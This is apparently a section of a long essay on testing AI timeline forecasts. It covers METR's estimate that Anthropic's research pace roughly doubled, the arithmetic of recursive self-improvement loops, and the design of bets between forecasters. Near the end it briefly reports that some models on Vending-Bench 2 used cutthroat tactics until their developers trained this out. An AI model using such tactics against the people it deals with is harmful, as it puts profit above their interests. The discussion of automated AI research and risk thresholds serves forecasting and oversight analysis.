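Measuring progress on benchmarks requires comparing this year's models with last year's, not with those of an imaginary company. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When Mythos Preview appeared, the index gained six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months, progress returned to its old rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin thought in July that the jump probably came from training a much larger model, and that it would be a big deal if progress sped up again with Anthropic's next release.

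METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The benchmark index alone gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

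The acceleration is clearest in models the public cannot use. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only public models could see one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. Naam published *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September, before METR's report, and thought OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. His objection to benchmarks also applies to METR's finding, since METR measured well-specified tasks.

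The estimate also depends on how METR calculated it. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternative choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain that drop, METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' abilities, which would exaggerate the gain and support Ben's view, or that it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would support Ana's.

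METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in compute and that half continued at its old rate, software progress must have tripled in speed for the overall rate to double. METR does not say what share of the earlier progress came from compute.

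These results favour the short-timeline side. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. In the most cautious of Wiblin's possibilities, Anthropic could replace all its staff with AI and only double its pace. METR found about that much acceleration while AI mostly assisted people and did nothing fully on its own. Long-timeline forecasters can reply that a speed-up of 1.1 times is still within the range of estimates, or that the first doubling was easier than later ones will be. Nobody can calculate how many bits they lost, because none of them had published a probability of a doubling by October 2026.

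Anthropic's staff may have weakened the case for a self-sustaining loop by reporting such large productivity gains from AI. If AI made them 12 times as productive but made research only 1.8 times as fast, then a is about 0.24 (12^0.24 ≈ 1.8) and the loop needs an r above 4. If it really made them three times as productive, with the same research speedup, a is about 0.53 and an r of 2 is enough. These figures are rough, partly because not everyone at Anthropic uses the best internal model. But a very large gain in individual productivity with a modest rise in the pace of progress is what someone who believes in a computing bottleneck should expect.

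METR saw no evidence that computing for training or experiments, data, or a shortage of better algorithms would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. This finding bears directly on a and is the strongest outside reply to the computing argument so far. But METR was not confident in it, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

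Readers cannot check the reasoning, since Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR says that the company withheld a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason is good, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that would best show how the loop works.

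### How much warning the signal would give

In a loop with r at 2 and a at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.2 months and the third takes 3. An observer who wants to see the time shrink twice before believing in the loop has to wait 13 months. In the formula, all the remaining doublings together take about seven more. Real research would hit some limit before completing them all, but the observer would already have used up much of the warning time.

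Reporting takes up some of the remaining time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. From her own reading of the main assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

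A weaker loop would leave more time but would be harder to distinguish from ordinary progress. If a × r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months, and an observer could watch for years without seeing the trend bend. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Lifland expects much evidence that separates the two views before strong AGI, but thinks people will need to interpret it carefully. In his comments on Second Thoughts, he worried that many would not change their minds because there might be no obviously conclusive evidence.

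### A test that both sides could accept

The two sides should bet on the overall pace, since both can accept a high share of AI-written code and neither can observe uplift. The threshold has to be above a doubling, because METR thinks the pace has already doubled and a doubling is compatible with some long-timeline forecasts. The table gives one possible version of the bet.

| Term | Specification |
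|---|---|
| Quantity | Growth of Anthropic's capability index from November 2026 to October 2027, including unreleased models, divided by its growth rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Threshold | 3 or more |
| Condition | Training compute has grown no faster than its earlier trend |
| Judge | METR, or another outside evaluator with the same access, which may publish the verdict even if Anthropic removes the evidence |
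| Date | The judge publishes by 31 December 2027, with a provisional reading after six months |
| Void if | Anthropic or a government halts training for two months or more, or most of the benchmarks saturate |

A measured pace of 3 would probably rule out a true pace of 2, because METR's confidence interval began about a fifth below its central estimate, and a fifth below 3 is 2.4. The condition on compute keeps Ana from winning just because Anthropic bought more chips. The judge is realistic, since Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessors'. Anthropic also expects its published measurements to change if companies coordinate to slow down, so the bet needs the clause about a halt.

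Nobody has stated a probability for this event. Among short-timeline forecasters, Todd's extrapolation and the AI Futures Project's November forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 both suggest a high one, and Wiblin said in July that fully automated AI research in 2027 was "imaginable". Narayanan and Kapoor, who have longer timelines, expect automation to increase gradually, which is consistent with most outcomes. Narayanan could also accept any result without changing his forecast for the rest of the economy, so this is a weaker test of his view than of Erdil's long-timeline forecast.

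Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance that the pace reaches 3, and Ben gives 15%. If it does, the evidence favors Ana by 2 bits, and if it does not, the evidence favors Ben by 1.1. The expected evidence is 0.76 bits if Ana is right and 0.62 if Ben is, more than ten times what Christiano and Yudkowsky could expect from their Olympiad bet. These figures assume the judge gets the answer right. If noisy benchmarks led the judge to the wrong verdict one time in five, whichever answer was correct, the expected evidence would fall to a little over 0.2 bits.

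## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The overall pace of AI research would make a better test than most of the events people have bet on. The table compares eight of those events. The least-known bet is on American unemployment, between Vasco Grilo, who largely shares the view that AI is a normal technology, and the superforecaster David Manheim. Under the terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo will give $2,000 to a charity Manheim chooses if the rate averages more than 8% in 2027, and otherwise Manheim will give $1,000 to a charity Grilo chooses.

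| Outcome in dispute | Proposed observation | Probabilities | Resolves | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sudden takeoff will be (2021) | AI wins Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky 16% | July 2025 | 1 bit for Yudkowsky, and both men had underestimated progress |
| Whether dangerous AI is three to seven years away (2022) | Two of seven milestones arrive by 2026, or by 2030 | For 2030, Barnett 50–75%, Helm-Burger above 75% | Both sceptics conceded in 2023 | The milestones were easier than they looked |
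| When AI can do remote jobs (2023) | AI can stand in for Kokotajlo's engineers within four years | Kokotajlo at least 50%, Erdil roughly 17% by implication | November 2027 | Open |
| Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 (2023) | METR or a similar group finds dangerous abilities by 2030 | Concerned group 25%, sceptics 1% | End of 2030 | Open, but the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement |
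| How capable AI will be in 2027 (2024) | AI can do eight of ten tasks | Brundage above 91%, Marcus below 91% | End of 2027 | Open |
| Whether AI transforms the world within years or decades (2025) | AI books flights as reliably as a travel agent | None stated | End of 2029 | Open, and the two sides agree about most of what comes before strong AGI |
| When human-level AI arrives (2025 survey) | Five benchmark scores | Higher forecasts from people with earlier dates | End of 2025 | No clear difference in accuracy |
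| How soon AI takes people's jobs (2025) | US unemployment averages above 8% in 2027 | Manheim above 33%, Grilo below 33% | January 2028 | Open |

### Five causes of failure

Several attempts to find a distinguishing observation failed because both sides extrapolated the same trend. Christiano and Yudkowsky did this with machine translation, as did experts and superforecasters in 2026 when they forecast METR's time horizon for December. Barnett did too, since he expected to lose the 2030 bet and accepted it because the odds were favorable.

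In other cases the two sides could accept the same number and disagree about what followed from it. Narayanan and the AI Futures Project did this with surveys of AI use, and Erdil does it with progress in mathematics. Such disagreements can persist after new evidence arrives. A later commenter on *AI Timelines*, the written dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, judged that AI had progressed substantially faster than in Erdil's median world and somewhat more slowly than Kokotajlo seemed to expect for 2024. The commenter still thought the dialogue's main disagreements were unresolved. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about what stands between current systems and AGI, so misjudging the pace did not settle their dispute.

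Yudkowsky's theory and *AI 2027* share a different problem. In both, the world changes abruptly only after AI crosses a threshold, and before then they allow for much the same economy that their opponents expect. Separating the two sides would therefore take evidence about the process that is supposed to carry AI over the threshold, such as AI speeding up its own development, rather than more surveys of the ordinary economy.

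Some forecasts are also too broad for one event to count much against them. Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from 2027 to 2085, and Christiano gave a 30% chance to the fast takeoff he was arguing against. This breadth is often a strength, since narrowing a range just to make it easier to refute makes the forecast worse.

The remaining cause is a proxy that measures something other than the quantity in dispute. Marcus and Brundage used prize-winning novels as a proxy for general ability. Manheim said his unemployment forecast rested partly on shorter timelines and partly on pessimism about American economic policy and the risk of a recession. If a recession pushes unemployment to 9%, he will win the bet even if AI has displaced nobody. Thomas Kwa of METR said he would probably take Grilo's side, because robots would not be ready by 2027 and companies could afford to keep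 hiring people. He added that 2029 could be different, so the bet might not separate him from someone with a much longer timeline.

Unemployment may also rise too late to separate the forecasters. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take four years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly outclassing the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He expects AI to take longer than that to spread through workplaces, so in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI exists before job figures show AI's full effect.

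Bettors sometimes know that their proxy is poor. One party to the bet in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025) expected continued losses to drive investors away. He called the agreed revenue criteria a compromise and "rather indirect" for capturing this view. He had asked for high odds and accepted worse criteria in exchange.

### Why people refuse bets, and what refusals reveal

People's willingness to bet on an event can be very different from how much they would learn from it, as Grilo's standing offers to people with short timelines show. In January 2025, in *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, he offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that Metaculus would not record the arrival of superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. He messaged prominent people who worry about AI, without success. He thought the most likely reason was that people did not really believe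 in short timelines.

His own arithmetic supports a duller explanation. A person who bets on superintelligence profits only if it arrives, the loser pays, and the money is still worth having. Grilo's example gives a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of receiving the money after a win, for an expected profit of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8% of the stake. If t is the chance that the winnings arrive and keep their value, the bettor breaks even at a probability of

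1/(1 + t).

That is 56% when t is 80%, 67% when it is 50% and 83% when it is 20%. Lifland's median for AGI at the time was 2032, so the offer was bad by his forecast. Kokotajlo's was 2027, which made superintelligence by the end of 2028 roughly an even chance, so a modest doubt about payment would have been enough to justify refusing. Neither man's refusal would have shown that he doubted his own timeline. Grilo was willing to agree on a later deadline. This solves the problem for anyone who thinks payment reasonably likely, but it ties the money up for longer.

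Having money tied up deters traders even when nobody fears the end of the world. Suppose a market puts an event at 50% and Ana thinks it 60% likely. She expects a 20% profit, but if the market takes five years to resolve, that is only 3.7% a year, less than the 5% real return Grilo expects from shares. She has good reason not to trade, even though she thinks the price is wrong. The trader who pushed the Olympiad market down from 58% to 40% complained about tied-up money in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Someone replying on Manifold's behalf suggested interest-free loans for small bets, or short-term markets on what the long-term price would be.

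If the optimist pays in advance, as Caplan did in his bet with Yudkowsky, the bet avoids the problem of worthless winnings. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes Caplan's payment of $250 to Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI. Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet that Grilo made with Colbourn in 2024. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn will owe €20,000 in January 2028.

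Paying the pessimist first turns the bet into a loan. The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that Colbourn could have borrowed the money elsewhere for less. Colbourn would have to repay either a bank or Grilo only if humanity survives, so the cheaper loan is better for him whatever probability he gives to extinction. Doubling the money in three years and eight months is about 21% interest a year, and the terms a pessimist will accept depend mostly on what other lenders charge. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and could not get a bank loan, and that his main purpose was to show how seriously he takes the risk.

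The wording of a bet can favour one side even if neither side intends it. Grilo's proposed bet relied on a Metaculus question about the interval between "weak" AGI and superintelligence, and a commenter worried that the definition of weak AGI might make the question unresolvable. Grilo replied that an ambiguous result would cancel the bet and so reduce its value to both parties. But the ambiguity would matter mainly after superintelligence had arrived, so it would cancel the short-timeline side's wins but not Grilo's.

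Concern for reputation discourages some bets and encourages others. Christiano was uneasy about the Olympiad bet because he expected most people in deep learning to side with Yudkowsky, and he would have preferred to be nearer 50%. A reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer complained that people with long timelines can look calm and virtuous by offering bets, while people raising an alarm look desperate. Manheim thought his odds were close to fair and bet mainly to put his pessimism on record. Another commenter, Dan Keys, objected that bets tell onlookers more when both parties think they have a large advantage. His objection also applies to offers from the short-timeline side. *A bet for Samo Burja* staked $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, which is profitable only above 91%. Its author could not afford a larger stake after leaving a well-paid job three years earlier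 to work on AI safety, and the lost salary is probably better evidence of sincerity than the bet.

### Why twenty benchmarks are not twenty observations

Even if no single event is decisive, many weak ones together might distinguish two forecasters. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast twenty benchmark scores with the same uncertainty about each, and Ana's central forecast is always half a standard deviation above Ben's. One result provides 0.18 bits of evidence on average, so twenty independent results would provide 3.6 bits, or odds of slightly more than ten to one.

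Benchmark results are far from independent. Averaging the scores cancels out the errors peculiar to each benchmark but not the error they share when one new model raises most of them. If any two results have a correlation of ρ on either forecast, n results are worth as much as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between results | Twenty results are worth | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
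| 0 | 20 independent results | 3.6 bits |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.2 bits |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.54 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.34 bits |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.22 bits |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand benchmarks provide less evidence than two independent results. If each year brought one such batch, independent of the last, it would take nearly ten years to reach odds of ten to one. The same correction applies to the 2022 tournament. If its four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 6 bits, or odds of about 65 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the total falls to about 2.4 bits, or odds of about 5 to 1.

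Correlation is useful if the two sides disagree about the pattern of results instead of the overall level. Suppose that Ana and Ben expect the same average across the twenty benchmarks, ten of which test tidy, checkable tasks and ten of which test messy ones. Ana expects a smaller gap between the two sets, with every messy score half a standard deviation above Ben's forecast and every tidy score half a standard deviation below it. If a model is better than expected at everything, both sets of scores rise and the gap between them changes little. With the same correlation of 0.5, the twenty results now provide 7.2 bits, twice as much as if they were independent. This is a best case, because messy work is harder to score and the calculation assumes that whatever raises one set raises the other equally. But it suggests that people have mostly been betting on the wrong feature of the data, the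 overall level instead of the pattern.

### Have the debaters looked hard enough?

When readers criticised his milestones, Barnett replied that good bets about AI timelines are "really damn hard" to come up with and invited them to suggest better ones. A critic could answer that few people have tried for long. Christiano and Yudkowsky each spent a few hours thinking about the Olympiad. Barnett had not read the MATH problems. The two teams that agreed about flight booking in 2029 never wrote down their probabilities, which would have taken minutes. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was probably the largest missed opportunity, because it surprised people and no long-timeline forecaster had published a probability for it.

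Forecasters also disagree widely about some particular events. In his exchange with Grilo, Kwa raised the question of whether world energy use will grow by 25% in a single year before 2035. He put the AI experts' median near 30% and the superforecasters' below 1%. With probabilities of 30% and 1%, the expected evidence is 1.1 bits if the experts are right and 0.45 bits if the superforecasters are, at least nine times what the Olympiad bet offered. Grilo proposed staking $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000. Kwa thought the bet was profitable for him but did not want to make a large one, partly because financial markets would probably give better odds on something so unlikely. Market bets have a drawback that *Betting on AI risk* calls path dependency, which means that an investor who bets against AI companies can run out of money before turning out to be right.

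The energy question has the usual defect of resolving too late. It cannot resolve "no" until 2035, by which time most people with short timelines expect to have seen AGI. A "yes" would require growth of 25% in a year, which would itself be a sign that the transformation had begun.

The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week search is evidence against the critic, because its best question would have closed only about 5% of the gap. Kokotajlo and Erdil found a much better test over dinner. The comparison is unfair to the institute, whose participants disagreed about catastrophe as well as dates, but it suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem. Kokotajlo and Erdil had already spent hours working out why they disagreed, and their test addressed that reason directly.

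The critic is therefore right to object to vague wording, careless proxies and unstated probabilities, which forecasters could fix with more work. But that work would not separate two people who expect the same events until AGI arrives, and it should not narrow a forecast that is broad because the forecaster is uncertain. Disagreements about how AI develops are the most promising place to look for observations that would separate the two sides.

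### Four unresolved disputes

The four cruxes Wiblin sees between short and long timelines all concern how AI develops. Two of them are which skills AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, and how much a shortage of chips would then limit the gain. Direct answers to these two will come only when a company automates its research, which is too late for a good test. The pace measured at Anthropic gives an earlier, partial answer to the question about chips.

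Wiblin also asks whether current models lack abilities that existing training methods hardly develop, such as learning from few examples or having original insights. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. The model worked methodically through the possible approaches until one succeeded, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin did not shorten his timeline. He says he would have if the model's reasoning had shown it suddenly seeing the problem in a new way, because developers do not train directly for that and even the best mathematicians seldom manage it. But this would make a poor bet, because both sides might think such an insight unlikely in any given year, and they would need a panel to decide whether one had occurred.

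The remaining dispute is the best candidate. AI companies train models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, and it is unclear how much this improves their work on tasks that nobody can check quickly. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might be enough to reach human level. If it helps only a little, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain a mediocre manager, much as Erdil expects.

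Recent results give some support to both short and long timelines. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified professional tasks, the best models beat human experts about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the later graders were AI models. But on AA-Briefcase, which gives a model a month's worth of disorganised office work, Fable met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. A San Francisco shop that Claude runs went from $94,000 in the bank to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

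Wiblin regrets that no evaluation can show whether the gap between tidy and messy work is shrinking. He doubts that the two can share a scale, because it is unclear what "20% better" at one and "10% better" at the other would mean. Forecasters could avoid the need for a shared scale if each published a range for every benchmark in advance. A judge could then score each result by where it fell in those ranges.

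One possible component is Vending-Bench 2, which gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. At that growth rate, models would pass the human mark around spring 2027, so a forecaster who expects weak spillover should be willing to bet that they won't. The score is imperfect because some recent models earned less after their developers trained them to avoid cutthroat tactics.

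Kokotajlo might still dismiss a failing shop, as he did Cotra's video-game test, because he expects AI to transform research without such skills. A test of his forecast would have to draw its messy tasks from AI research itself, such as choosing which experiments to run and recognising when a result is wrong. People would have to grade the answers without knowing which came from a machine.
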